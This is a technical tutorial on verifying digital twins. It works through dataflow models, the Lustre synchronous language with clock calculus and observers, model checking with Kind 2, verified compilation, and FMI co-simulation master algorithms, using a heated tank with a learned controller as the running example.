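The basic model doesn't represent time, but a designer can add an execution time to each component. Suppose one firing takes the sensor 10 milliseconds, the averager 5, the controller 50 and the actuator 20, and each component handles one firing at a time. A cycle then takes 115 milliseconds. This is 20 less than the sum of all the firings (40 + 5 + 50 + 40 = 135), because the sensor can process the first two temperatures while the actuator computes the next two.

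A program finds this figure by simulating the graph with every component firing as early as possible. Ghamarian and colleagues explain that the firings eventually settle into a repeating pattern, from which the program can calculate the exact throughput. The throughput here is one cycle per 115 milliseconds. The latency, from the fourth reading to the first temperature that depends on it, is 5 + 50 + 20 = 75 milliseconds. Each cycle covers four seconds of the tank's operation, so the twin has plenty of time to spare.

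If the execution times are upper limits and the components don't compete for a processor, these results are guarantees, because finishing one firing early can't make a later value late. The limits must come from studying the software and the processor, since the dataflow graph contains no information about either.

Smaller buffers save memory but can slow a system down, because components have to wait for space. *Throughput-Buffering Trade-Off Analysis for Scenario-Aware Dataflow Models* (Alizadeh Ara, Geilen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which throughput rises from 1/24 to 1/22 to 1/14 as the total buffer size grows from 7 to 8 to 12. Roumage and colleagues report that finding the smallest possible memory is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. It's much easier to show that some finite amount is enough.

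Even with execution times, the model does not require the sensor to fire once per second. An extension called PolyGraph lets the designer give some components a frequency and a starting delay, and check whether a processor can meet them.

### A loop that passes every check and overheats

None of these checks uses the values themselves. Roumage and colleagues point out that a designer needs to know only how many values a component takes and produces, and can treat the rest as a black box. This is convenient for a learned controller, because the balance equations are the same however large its neural network is, as long as it always turns one mean into two commands.

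It also means that a dangerous controller can pass the same checks as a good one. Suppose the controller applies the earlier learned rule to the mean instead of a single reading, and sends the result twice. The tank starts at 40, with four initial temperatures of 40. The first mean is 40, so both commands are 10, and the actuator holds each of them for two ticks. The heater therefore runs at full power for four ticks, as it did with the memory cell that kept an old reading, and the tank again reaches 60.6, above its limit, within the first cycle. The same rule settled the tank safely at 50 when it ran at every tick, but averaging and holding make it respond too slowly for this plant, even though the loop's rates are balanced.

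*Automated analysis and simulation of control systems using dataflow* (Hofstra, 2018) describes a tool that automatically converts a control engineer's block diagram into synchronous dataflow. The tool could analyse and simulate a simple loop with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It could analyse but not simulate a more complex control system. It also needed a special representation of the plant, and Hofstra found that it handled interaction with the outside world only to a limited extent. So it's easier to check the rates in a control loop than to work out what the loop does to its plant.

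### Letting the rates change

Fixed rates are inconvenient when a system has to behave differently at different times. For example, it might make sense for the tank's controller to respond faster near the limit, or to send an alarm only when something is wrong.

For the alarm, a marker like the earlier one for "no reading" is enough. Roumage and colleagues describe a version of PolyGraph that sends such empty values. This keeps the rates fixed, but the channel has to carry values even when there is nothing to report.

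Cyclo-static dataflow allows rates that change in a fixed, repeating pattern. The averager could take one reading per firing, keep a running total, and emit a mean only on every fourth firing, so the reading channel needs only one slot. A checker solves the balance equations for whole patterns and then counts the firings within them. The averager goes through one pattern, or four firings, per cycle of the loop. *Modeling, Analysis, and Hard Real-time Scheduling of Adaptive Streaming Applications* (2018) requires both a positive solution and a schedule without deadlock, as in the basic model. A program can still decide whether both conditions hold, because the whole pattern is fixed in advance.

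In scenario-aware dataflow, the system switches between modes, each with its own rates. Near the limit, the averager could take two readings and the controller could emit one command, which gives the repetition vector (2, 1, 1, 1). A cycle in either mode starts and ends with four temperatures on the feedback channel, so the twin can switch modes after any cycle. For a related model with a finite number of configurations, *PRUNE* (2018) checks each configuration as an ordinary synchronous dataflow graph and takes the largest buffer that any of them needs.

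*Scenario-Aware Dataflow* (Theelen, Geilen and colleagues) reports that designers can still analyse correctness and performance before the system runs, and demonstrates this on video and audio decoders. The model also allows mode changes in the middle of a cycle, but these need extra conditions so that the components agree on the current mode. The choice of mode may also be non-deterministic, so the twin has one behaviour only if the sequence of modes follows from the data or is treated as another input.

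Parameterised dataflow uses symbols for rates, which avoids listing every mode. *SPDF* (Fradet, Girault and Poplavko, 2012) allows a rate to be a product of whole numbers and parameters. If the averager takes 2p readings and the controller emits p commands, the balance equations have the solution (2p, 1, 1, p) for every p. Setting p = 2 gives the original loop, and p = 1 gives the faster one. The SPDF test multiplies together the production rates round a loop, does the same for the consumption rates, and requires the two products to be identical as formulas. Here both are 2p. If the averager always took four readings while the controller emitted p commands, the products would be 2p and 4, and the test would reject the graph even though it works when p is 2.

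Deadlock is harder to check when rates depend on parameters. Fradet and colleagues require at least one channel in each loop to start with enough values for its reader to complete all its firings in a cycle. The sensor needs 2p temperatures per cycle, so if p can be as large as 5, the feedback channel must start with 10. If p has no stated maximum, that channel fails the test.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With p fixed at 2, the loop can start with three temperatures and one reading, because the sensor soon supplies the other three readings. But neither channel has the four values the condition requires. A checker for parameterised graphs may therefore reject a loop that would run.

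In Boolean dataflow, the data determine where values go. A switch component reads a true-or-false value and sends the next value down one of two channels. A select component does the reverse, taking its next value from one of two channels. If both use the same true-or-false stream, every value sent down a branch has a matching read at the other end. If they use different streams, the balance depends on how often each stream is true, so the checker can no longer ignore the streams' values.

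With switches and selects, a designer can build loops that repeat until a computed condition holds, and such graphs can simulate any Turing machine. Roumage and colleagues explain that it is therefore undecidable in general whether a graph runs in bounded memory or can deadlock, as it is for Kahn networks. A program can still decide both for some restricted classes of graph. *BPDF*, for example, combines whole-number parameters with true-or-false ones that turn channels on and off during a cycle. It allows those changes only at certain points, which is enough for a program to check both properties in advance.

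The best compromise between what a model can express and what a program can check about it depends on the plant. Roumage and colleagues scored the models that can't simulate a Turing machine on both criteria. Many controlled plants have several modes and real-time deadlines for only some of their parts. For such systems, PolyGraph, its dynamic version and two other models that combine timing with changing modes scored best.

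## Synchronous languages: ticks, clocks and observers

Fixed rates make memory predictable, but they severely restrict behaviour that depends on data. Synchronous languages allow more of this behaviour by giving every component the same tick. At each tick, every active component reads its inputs and computes its outputs once, and the language treats this reaction as if it took no time. The oldest of these languages, Signal, Esterel and Lustre, date from the 1980s.

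Real computation takes time, and the synchronous hypothesis is the assumption that each reaction finishes before the next tick. Garoche and Pesin (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which programs read their inputs at the start of a fixed period and write their outputs as soon as they finish. They can write in any order, as long as they all write before the next period starts.

An engineer can therefore reason about ticks alone and check the hypothesis separately by comparing the longest possible reaction time with the period. If the tank's controller sometimes takes longer than its one-second period, the hypothesis fails, and proofs about ticks no longer apply to the running system.

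### Equations over streams

A Lustre program consists of nodes, which are functions from input streams to output streams. Inside a node, each equation defines a stream, so y = x + z means that y equals the sum of x and z at every tick. The equations can come in any order. Three operators deal with time:

- 0 fby x ("followed by") is 0 at the first tick and the previous value of x at every later one.
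- x when c has the value of x at ticks where the true-or-false stream c is true, and no value at the others.
- merge c y z takes its value from y when c is true and from z when c is false. The stream it doesn't use must have no value at that tick.

The table applies them to the tank's temperatures, with c true at every other tick.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 46 | 48.4 | 49.36 | 49.74 |
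| c | true | false | true | false | true |
| 0 fby x | 0 | 40 | 46 | 48.4 | 49.36 |
| x when c | 40 | | 48.4 | | 49.74 |
| h | 40 | 40 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 49.74 |

The last row comes from the equation h = merge c (x when c) ((0 fby h) when not c), which holds the latest sample until a new one arrives. The memory cell that let the Kahn version of the tank overheat did the same job, but the scheduler determined how old its reading was. Here the stream c determines the reading's age, so every run with the same c gives the same temperatures. The tank can still overheat if c stays false for too long, but a single test with that c will reveal it.

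Lustre's nodes are Kahn processes because a node can't test whether a stream has a value at the current tick (Pouzet, *Clocks in Kahn Process Networks*, 2019). Kahn's theorem therefore applies, so a Lustre program has one behaviour for each choice of inputs. In *Synchronous Kahn Networks* (1996), Paul Caspi and Marc Pouzet showed that a synchronous program corresponds to a Kahn network that needs no queues, because each value is used at the tick that produces it. They also showed that a compiler can check for this the same way it checks types.

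### Clocks as types

The clock of a stream is the set of ticks at which it has a value. The base clock, written as a dot, includes every tick. If `x` is on the base clock, then `x when c` has the clock `. on c`, which includes only the ticks at which `c` is true. A compiler uses a set of rules called the clock calculus to work out the clock of every expression and reject programs whose clocks don't match. Addition, for example, requires both inputs to have the same clock.

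This rule excludes the expression x + (x when c), because the left operand has the clock "." and the right operand has ". on c". At a tick where c is false, x has a value but there is nothing to add to it. Under Kahn's rules, the value would wait in a queue. With c true at every other tick, the sums would be 40 + 40, 46 + 48.4, then 48.4 + 49.74. Each temperature would wait longer than the one before, and the queue would grow without bound.

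The programmer can fix the expression by specifying what to add when `c` is false, for instance `x + merge c (x when c) (0 when not c)`. Both operands of `+` then have a value at every tick.

Unlike the rates in synchronous dataflow, the condition c can depend on data. The check stays fast because the compiler compares conditions by name instead of working out when they are true. It therefore rejects x + (x when c) even if c is true at every tick. It also rejects an example from Pouzet, a node that outputs each of its inputs twice, because the output is faster than the input, even though the node needs only bounded memory. Lustre avoids the undecidability of Kahn networks by rejecting some harmless programs along with the harmful ones.

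An extension called n-synchrony accepts some of these programs. The programmer marks where a buffer may go, and the compiler calculates its size from the two clocks. Suppose a sensor sends readings at the first two ticks of every four, and a logger reads at the second and fourth. After each of the four ticks, the number of values written minus the number read is 1, 1, 1 and 0. The difference is always 0 or 1, so the logger never reads from an empty buffer and a single slot is enough.

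### Every loop needs a delay

A program whose clocks match may still be impossible to run. The equation x = x + 1 passes the clock calculus, but it makes x depend on its own value at the same tick. Lustre compilers catch this with a separate causality analysis, which requires every loop of dependencies to pass through a delay such as fby. The equation x = 0 fby (x + 1) passes both checks and counts 0, 1, 2 and so on.

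The analysis rejects such a loop even if its equation has a solution. In the Kahn loop that deadlocked for lack of an initial value, the first temperature had to satisfy x = 36 + 0.5(60 − x). The only solution is 44, but a Lustre compiler rejects the equation because it can't find an order in which to do the calculations.

In a control loop, the delay usually comes from the plant, because heat added during one tick changes the temperature at the next. A programmer who adds an extra `fby` just to satisfy the compiler makes the heater act on an older reading, which changes the loop's behaviour.

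### The tank with an observer

Here is the tank's twin with its learned controller:

```
node controller(r: real) returns (u: real);
var a, b: real;
let
  a = if r < 60.0 then 30.0 - 0.5*r else 0.0;
  b = if r < 40.0 then 20.0 - 0.5*r else 0.0;
  u = a - b;
tel

node tank(x0, e: real) returns (x: real);
var u: real;
let
  x = x0 -> pre (0.9*x + u);
  u = controller(x + e);
tel

node held(p: bool) returns (h: bool);
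let
  h = p and (true -> pre h);
tel

node limit(x0, e: real) returns (ok: bool);
var x: real;
let
  x = tank(x0, e);
  ok = held(x0 <= 60.0 and -1.0 <= e and e <= 1.0)
       => x <= 60.0;
  check ok;
tel
```

The streams a and b are the network's two ReLUs. The input x0 sets the starting temperature, and e is the sensor error. In this dialect, "x0 -> pre (...)" means the same as "x0 fby (...)". The arrow separates the first tick from the later ones, and pre gives the previous value.

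The node `limit` is an observer, a component that monitors other streams and outputs true as long as a required property holds. The helper node `held` outputs true if its input has been true at every tick until now, and Garoche and Pesin use an equivalent node in their observer. The output `ok` is therefore true if the temperature is at most 60, or if the start or a sensor error has broken the stated limits.

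The observer is written in ordinary Lustre, so engineers don't need a second language for requirements. The same node can also run alongside the real plant, read its measurements, and raise an alarm if `ok` becomes false.

### Induction over ticks

A model checker is a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every possible run, or to find a run that violates it. Kind 2 (2026) does this for Lustre. It passes the individual steps to an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution.

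For the tank, induction takes two steps. The base case is tick 0, where x equals x0 and is therefore at most 60. For the inductive step, the solver looks for any tick at which ok is true but becomes false at the next. The worst sensor error is −1, because it makes the tank seem cooler than it is. There are then two main cases:

- If x is at most 41, the heater runs at its full 10. The next temperature is at most 0.9 × 41 + 10 = 46.9.
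- If x is between 41 and 60, the heater gives 0.5(61 − x). The next temperature is 0.4x + 30.5, which is at most 54.5.

Neither case leads above 60, so the solver finds no such tick, and the property holds at every tick. This proof covers the learned rule for every starting level up to 60 and every allowed sequence of sensor errors, whereas the earlier proof covered only a controller with a cap of 6. If the controller had learned a target of 80, the solver would find a violation in which the tank goes from 60 to 64 in one tick.

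This simple induction can fail even when the property is true. Suppose the heater applies each command one tick late and starts with a stored command of 0. The temperature still never passes 60, but the solver can now return a tick with x at 60 and a stored command of 10, which leads to 64. The real loop never reaches that combination, but the induction hypothesis doesn't exclude it.

k-induction strengthens the hypothesis. It checks the first k ticks directly, then asks whether k good ticks in a row can lead to a bad one. With k = 2, the solver can still cheat by starting at 0 with an impossible stored command of 60. The next temperature is 60, the command computed from the reading near 0 is 10, and the tank again reaches 64. With k = 3, the last two commands must both come from the controller, which limits them to 10. The worst next temperature is then about 56.7, and the proof succeeds.

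Another way is to find an extra invariant. If the checker first proves that the stored command never exceeds 10, k = 2 is enough. Kind 2 searches for such invariants automatically by fitting templates to terms from the program. At the same time, other processes run k-induction and IC3, a method that works backwards from bad states. When a property is false, Kind 2 reports a sequence of inputs that violates it.

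A mistake in the assumptions can make a successful proof misleading. If the programmer had written "1.0 <= e and e <= -1.0", no sensor error would satisfy the condition, and ok would always be true, whatever the tank did. Kind 2 provides the form "check A provided B", which also tests whether B can ever hold.

The other comes from the arithmetic. Garoche and Pesin note that model checkers often assume ideal integers, whereas a sum in a real computer can overflow and become negative. Assuming ideal real numbers causes a similar problem, because the controller's computer rounds its results. The tank proof leaves 5.5 degrees between the worst-case next temperature and the limit, far more than any rounding error.

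### Requirements with deadlines

Adding a deadline turns "the tank eventually reaches 45" into a safety property. If the tank has to reach 45 within five ticks, the verdict is known by the fifth tick. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) expresses such requirements by adding a time window to the operators always, eventually and until.

Bellanger, Garoche and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers*, translated these operators into Lustre. Since an observer has to output something before the window closes, its verdict can be true, false or unknown. Once the verdict is true or false, it never changes. If the tank starts at 20, it is at 41.7 at tick 3 and 46.7 at tick 4, so the verdict on "reaches 45 within five ticks" is unknown at ticks 0 to 3 and true from tick 4 on. If the tank starts at 0, it is only at about 41 at tick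 5, and the verdict becomes false.

The translation could contain errors, so Bellanger and colleagues used Kind 2 to prove each operator's observer correct against the definition of the logic. Their version doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another. This excludes common requirements such as "whenever the tank's temperature falls below 30, it recovers to 45 within ten ticks", because the deadline starts again after each fall. An engineer can still write an observer for this requirement by hand, with a counter that starts when the temperature drops below 30 and stops when it reaches 45.

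### From the model to running code

The proofs so far are about the Lustre program, but the processor runs machine code, so a compiler error could make a proved program misbehave.

Industry uses SCADE, a commercial environment built on a language like Lustre. *A formally verified compiler for Lustre* (Bourke, 2023) lists the Airbus A340 and A380 among SCADE's uses, along with rail and nuclear systems. Manufacturers of such systems have to trace the low-level code back to the model. Garoche and Pesin explain that they can use SCADE's compiler for this because it is qualified under the standard DO-331. Qualification relies on evidence about how the tool was developed and tested, not on a mathematical proof that every translation is correct.

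Vélus, a research compiler for Lustre, does have such a proof, checked by the proof assistant Rocq. It translates Lustre into a form of C, which the verified compiler CompCert then turns into assembly code. According to *The CoCompiler* (Spargo, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), Vélus first simplifies the equations, then turns streams into stored state and puts the calculations in order, with a proof that each phase preserves the program's meaning. *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines* (Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet) extended the proof to programs that switch between modes.

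The main theorem applies to programs that the compiler accepts, given inputs of the right types. If the source program maps certain input streams to certain output streams, the assembly code reads exactly those inputs and writes exactly those outputs at every tick, forever. The theorem covers only the values and their order, so engineers still have to measure or calculate how long each tick takes.

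The original theorem also assumes that the program has no run-time errors. In *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler*, Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet give the example of a node that divides 42 by a countdown from 3. If nothing resets the countdown in time, the program divides by zero and the theorem doesn't apply. They wrote a new semantics in Kahn's style that represents errors explicitly, and used it to prove that the compiler's checks on types, clocks and dependencies rule out every error except those from arithmetic and logical operations.

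A proved property may also fail to hold in the compiled program if one tool does the proof and another compiles the program, because the two may interpret Lustre slightly differently. *Verifying Synchronous Dataflow Programs with SMTCoq* (2026) proposes to prevent this by proving properties against the definition of Lustre that the Vélus compiler uses. An SMT solver finds the proof, and Rocq rebuilds and checks it.

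### Neural networks in Lustre

The tank's controller is small enough to write out by hand. *Relaxed activation analysis of dataflow networks* (Gaudelier, Cohen and Potop Butucaru, 2026) shows how Lustre can express much larger networks and their training.

A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights over an image or signal, is written as a single equation: y = relu(conv2d(x, kernel) + bias). The convolution is a library function, which Lustre allows if the function has no side effects and always terminates. A network with two such layers is a node that uses the layer's node twice.

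A recurrent layer carries information from one tick to the next, for example to estimate how fast something is moving. It needs two equations. The first computes the output and next state from the input and current state, and the second is `state = init_state fby next_state`. The state stays inside the node, so the rest of the program doesn't have to pass it around.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a gating network that determines which of them to run. Many large language models use this design to save computation. In Lustre, expert 1 receives `x when c1`, where `c1` is true at the ticks when the gate selects that expert. At other ticks the expert has no input and doesn't run. A `merge` fills the gaps in its output with zeros, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by the gate.

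All three pass the ordinary clock calculus, but training causes problems. Gaudelier and colleagues add an input stream called `train`, which sets whether the network only computes its output at each tick or also learns. When it learns, backpropagation runs through the layers in reverse to find how each weight contributed to the error. The weights are also a stream, which `fby` carries to the next tick and which is corrected after every training tick.

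Expert 1 should calculate its correction only when the gate has selected it and the network is training. The program reaches this condition in two ways. Everything inside the expert already runs on c1, so the program selects the training ticks from it. The error signal comes from outside the expert and exists only at training ticks, so the program selects the ticks at which the gate chose expert 1.

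| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | true | true | false | false |
| train | true | false | true | false |
| train when c1 | true | false | | |
| c1 when train | true | | false | |

Both routes leave only tick 0, but their clocks are `. on c1 on (train when c1)` and `. on train on (c1 when train)`. The function that calculates the correction takes both streams as inputs, so their clocks must match. The old calculus compares the clocks piece by piece and rejects the program because the names differ and are in a different order.

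Programmers can work around this by padding both streams with default values so that they exist at every tick. Gaudelier and colleagues object that padding makes real-time scheduling less efficient and the program less modular, and that the problem comes up systematically with backpropagation. N-synchrony doesn't solve the problem either, because it can recognise that two periodic clocks are the same, but a gate's choices depend on data and follow no fixed period.

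The new calculus treats two clocks as equivalent if they start from the same base and apply the same set of conditions, in any order. Here both clocks use the set {c1, train}, so the compiler accepts the program. A program can apply the conditions in any order only if each one has a value at every tick where the program tests it. If the stream train existed only at the ticks when c1 was true, the program couldn't test train first.

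The change could have made the check much slower, since comparing expressions up to such equivalences is undecidable in general, but the restricted form avoids this. The algorithm goes through the program once. Whenever two clocks must match, it accepts them if they are equivalent, fills in a clock that is still unknown, or reports an error. Gaudelier and colleagues prove that it never assigns clocks that break the rules and always finds an assignment if one exists. Existing Lustre clocks keep their meaning. Some Signal compilers can also detect that such clocks are equal, but they need a general logic solver, which takes more computation and makes error messages harder to explain.

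A prototype compiler handles training, mixture-of-experts layers, pipelined execution and reinforcement learning. Efficient code for real-world networks is still future work.

An engineer who wants a learning controller inside a twin can use the check, together with the causality analysis, to guarantee that every part of the network runs exactly when its inputs are available, that no tick ends in deadlock, and that memory stays bounded. Gaudelier and colleagues point out that in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, mistakes of this kind can lead to unspecified behaviour or silent errors.

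None of this depends on whether the network's outputs are good. Suppose the tank's controller computes 0.5(p − r), clipped as before, and training adjusts the target p, which starts at 60. If training raises p to 80, the clocks stay the same and the program still compiles, but the tank overheats. To prove the limit of 60, the induction has to cover every value of p that training could produce. It succeeds as long as p never exceeds 71, but the clock calculus can't establish that bound.

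## Continuous physics and co-simulation

A Lustre program describes the tank only at its ticks, but the liquid also warms and cools between them. A differential equation covers every moment by giving the rate of change. For the tank it is

dx/dt = 0.105 (10u − x).

At constant heating u, the temperature moves towards 10u and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each second. A temperature of x becomes 0.9x + u after one second, so the tank's earlier equation samples this continuous change once per second.

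The twin of a larger plant has many such equations, usually spread over models that different teams built with different tools. According to the survey *Co-simulation* (2017), engineers can't simply merge these models because specialised tools often can't exchange them and suppliers don't want to disclose theirs. In co-simulation, each model stays in its own simulator, and the simulators run together and exchange values at agreed times.

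### Units and master algorithms

The usual standard for this is the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), which more than 170 tools support, according to the Modelica Association (2022), which maintains it. A supplier packages a simulator as a unit, a ZIP file containing program code and a description of the inputs and outputs. The code can be in compiled form, which hides the model from the buyer. Three operations do most of the work:

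- `set` gives an input a value.
- `get` returns the value of an output.
- `doStep` advances the unit's time by a given amount.

During a step, a unit normally receives no new values from the others, so it has to estimate its inputs, for example by holding the last value constant.

The program that calls these operations is the master algorithm, and the standard deliberately doesn't define one. Tripakis and Lee objected in *Compositional System Modeling with Interfaces* that FMI also left the exact meaning of the operations implicit and didn't discuss whether a simulation has only one possible result.

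### The order of calls

Suppose one unit contains the tank and another contains the learned controller. The tank is at 40 and the stored heater command is 0. *fmiSwap* (Ejersbo, Lausdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to write the master.

A Jacobi master sets every unit's inputs from the previous step's outputs and then steps all the units. The tank receives the stored 0 and cools to 36, while the controller computes a command of 10 for the next step. A Gauss-Seidel master steps one unit at a time and passes on its output immediately. If the controller goes first, the tank receives the 10 and warms to 46. If the tank goes first, it cools to 36, and the controller then responds to 36.

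| Second | Jacobi | Controller first | Tank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 36 | 46 | 36 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 49.9 | 49.5 |

All three runs use the same two units, but with a temperature limit of 52, the Jacobi run would fail and the other two would pass. The Jacobi master in effect creates the loop with the late heater command, which needed a stronger induction in Kind 2.

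The Jacobi result doesn't depend on the order of the units, because they all use values from the previous step, but the method adds a delay to every connection. Gauss-Seidel can avoid the delay, but its result may then depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which an engineer placed the units on a screen.

### Determinate composition

*Determinate composition of FMUs for co-simulation* (Broman, Brooks and colleagues, 2013) proposed master algorithms that remove this dependence. *FIDE* (Cremona, Lohstroh and colleagues) describes a development tool built on this work and explains that the results no longer depend on the units' names, when the program created them, or the order in which the master picks them. Each simulation step first passes values between the units and then advances time.

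The master uses each unit's declared dependencies to choose the order in which it passes values. An output depends directly on an input if changing the input changes the output before any time passes. The controller's command depends directly on the reading, but the tank's temperature doesn't depend directly on the heating, because heat takes time to change it. So the master gets the temperature, sets the controller's reading, gets the command and sets the tank's heating. The next temperature is 46, whichever unit is listed first.

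A larger model may have several orders that respect the dependencies, but they all give the same values. Each input takes its value from one particular output, and the master reads that output only after setting every input that the output directly depends on.

The units then have to advance by the same amount of time, but some may be unable to. Suppose the tank unit includes a mechanical cut-out that disconnects the heater at 58 degrees. To test it, engineers simulate a controller stuck at full power, with the tank at 56 degrees. The master saves the state of both units and proposes a step of one second. The controller completes the step, but the tank reaches 58 degrees after 0.44 seconds and stops there, so the two units are at different times. The master restores both states and repeats the step with 0.44 seconds, the smallest amount that any unit achieved. This works if a unit that can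 advance by some amount can also advance by any smaller amount.

The order of the `doStep` calls doesn't affect the result either. No values pass between units while they advance, each call changes only its own unit, and the minimum of a set of numbers is the same in any order. This reasoning applies only if each unit is itself determinate.

Going back to a saved state is called rollback, and FMI makes it optional. Thiele (2018), in *Implementation of multi-level scheduler for executing FMUs in parallel*, warns that rollback takes a lot of computation and that tool vendors may find it difficult or impossible to support. Broman and colleagues instead propose querying each unit beforehand for the largest step it will accept. Tripakis and Lee state that a unit that returns h must accept every step from 0 to h, which makes the returned value useful.

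FMI 2.0 had no such query, but the method can include one unit that supports neither the query nor rollback. The master can step that unit first, within the others' limit, and then advance the others by the same amount. The method can't include two such units, because one might advance a full second while the other stops after 0.44 seconds, and neither could go back.

### Several events at one instant

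When the tank reaches 58, the cut-out opens and the heater's power drops from 10 to 0. The loss of power then triggers an alarm. In the model, all of this happens at 0.44 seconds. If time is a single number, the power must have two values at that instant, and nothing records that the alarm came after the loss of power.

Superdense time solves this by adding a counter. Each event has a time stamp (t, n), where t is the ordinary time and n counts the events at that time:

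- (0.44, 0): the tank is at 58 and the power is 10.
- (0.44, 1): the cut-out is open and the power is 0.
- (0.44, 2): the alarm is on.

Stamps are ordered first by time t, then by n. A master can implement this with steps of length zero, which let a unit react without advancing the clock. FMI 2.0 did not allow zero-length steps in co-simulation. A modeller could give each reaction a small artificial delay instead, but those delays would then determine which event came first.

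Simulators also have to agree on when two events are simultaneous. *Hybrid co-simulation*, by Cremona, Lohstroh and colleagues, shows that floating-point numbers are unsuitable for this. If a sensor runs every 0.1 seconds and computes each time by adding 0.1 to the last, the eighth sum is 0.7999999999999999. A controller scheduled for 0.8 would run just after the sensor instead of at the same time. Treating nearby times as equal doesn't fix the problem. With a tolerance of 100 nanoseconds, 3.60 microseconds equals 3.67, and 3.67 equals 3.74, but 3.60 doesn't equal 3.74. The paper proposes counting time in whole numbers of a unit, such as a millisecond, that all the simulators agree on before they start.

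FMI 3.0 adopted some of these ideas. A unit can now return early from `doStep` when an event occurs, and a separate event mode uses superdense time. It also has clocks, which tick only in event mode and, like those in Lustre, specify when a group of variables has new values. `doStep` still uses floating-point time.

Event mode also matters for the simple loop without a cut-out. In ordinary stepping, FMI 3.0 requires a master that has set a unit's input to call `doStep` before getting an output. The controller therefore can't respond immediately to the reading of 40, as it must for the tank to reach 46. MathWorks' *Eliminate Single Step Delay in Co-Simulation FMU Using Event Mode* describes the same delay in Simulink and shows how to remove it with event mode.

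Another addition, scheduled execution, lets an outside scheduler interrupt one part of a unit to run a more urgent part. This helps with real-time deadlines, but the unit's programmer must protect any data the parts share, or the races that Kahn's rules exclude can return. Vanommeslaeghe, Gomes and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown that FMI 3.0's clocks and event mode could faithfully reproduce the established discrete-event formalisms.

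Hybrid synchronous languages avoid much of this by putting the physics and the software in one program. Bliudze and colleagues describe adding differential equations to synchronous languages as one of three main lines of work on systems that combine computers with physical processes. In Zélus, which Timothy Bourke and Marc Pouzet developed, the tank's differential equation can be written alongside Lustre-style equations for the controller. A numerical solver computes the temperature until the next event, and the discrete equations then react in zero time.

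The Zélus compiler uses types to keep discrete and continuous time separate. For example, it rejects a program that uses the "previous" value of a continuously changing temperature, because that value would come from the solver's last internal step and so depend on the solver's settings. The disadvantage is that users have to write every part in Zélus, including parts that suppliers deliver only as compiled units.

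### Algebraic loops

The master could order the calls for the tank because the temperature didn't depend directly on the heating. Suppose that the sensor sits close to the heating element, so that each unit of heating immediately raises its reading by 1 degree. With the tank at 40, the reading and the command now depend on each other:

r = 40 + u

u = 0.5(60 − r)

This is an algebraic loop, so no order of `get` and `set` calls works, and Broman and colleagues' method doesn't cover it. A Lustre compiler rejects such a loop for the same reason.

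A master can search for a solution by trial. Starting from u = 0, its commands are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, approaching the solution of 6.67. If each unit of heating instead raises the reading by 3 degrees, the commands alternate between 10 and 0 forever, although u = 4 is a solution. Newton's method, which also uses the slopes of the equations, finds that solution in one step from 0. But it needs the units to supply their slopes, and FMI makes this optional.

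There can also be more than one solution. If the tank were at 60 and a fault made the reading fall by 2 degrees per unit of heating, every command from 0 to 10 would be a solution. The command the simulation used would then depend on the master's first guess, and the twin would no longer have exactly one behaviour.

Trial and error is also awkward in FMI during ordinary stepping, because the master has to roll the units back to their saved states and repeat `doStep` for every guess. In event mode, it can repeat `set` and `get` without rollback.

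### Checking the master algorithm

A master algorithm is a program, so a model checker can analyse it. *Behavioural Models for FMI Co-simulations* (Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Amálio, 2016) presents a formal model of the calls that masters may make and the responses that units may give. The paper uses this model to check several master algorithms, including Broman and colleagues' rollback method.

They found that the example in the FMI standard was not a valid algorithm, because it assumed that no unit ever reports a fatal error. The standard's current example still comes with a warning that its error handling is "very rudimentary", so an engineer who copies it into a twin will get the same rudimentary error handling.

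Cavalcanti and colleagues can prove that a master terminates and is deterministic. They leave out the values inside the units to keep the checking feasible, so the proof covers only the order of calls and the handling of errors. Their model is also limited to discrete time.

The suitable order for advancing the units can also depend on how they are implemented. In *Semantics of Co-simulation Algorithms with Simulator Contracts*, Gomes, Lúcio and Vangheluwe give three algorithms for the same pair of connected units. All three respect the connections, but each suits a different implementation. For example, a controller unit that samples its input many times during each step may need the tank's temperature at the end of the step, in which case the tank has to advance first.

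Gomes and colleagues therefore have each unit declare its direct dependencies and whether it expects an input from a unit that has already advanced. A logic program can then search for an order that meets all the declarations. They stress that meeting the declarations is necessary but not sufficient for correct results. *Verification and synthesis of co-simulation algorithms subject to algebraic loops* addresses the harder cases where units form loops or the step size changes.

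### The same wrong answer every time

A co-simulation can produce wrong numbers even when its master is determinate. Suppose an analogue circuit replaces the digital controller and adjusts the heating continuously by the same rule. Each unit solves its own equations exactly, but the tank unit holds the command constant between exchanges. If the temperature starts at 40, its simulated value after one second therefore depends on how often the units exchange values.

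| Time between exchanges | Temperature after one second |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 46.0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 45.2 |
| 0.1 seconds | 44.8 |
| Exact solution | 44.7 |

All of the error comes from estimating the tank's input. Gomes and colleagues note that in a continuous co-simulation without algebraic loops, the growth of such estimation errors dominates the growth of the total error. For the original digital controller, which actually holds its command for a second, 46 is the correct answer.

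With four seconds between exchanges, the simulated tank again overheats to 60.6 and then keeps swinging between about 40 and 60, while the exact solution rises smoothly to 50. Every run gives the same false result, so the choice of step size can determine whether a requirement seems to hold.

Infrequent exchanges can also hide events completely. The FMI standard shows a simulation of a bouncing ball with exchanges every 0.1 seconds. None of the recorded points shows the ball touching the floor, so an observer that reads values only at exchanges would miss every contact. With early return, the exchanges include the moments of contact, and with event mode, the record has the values both before and after each bounce.

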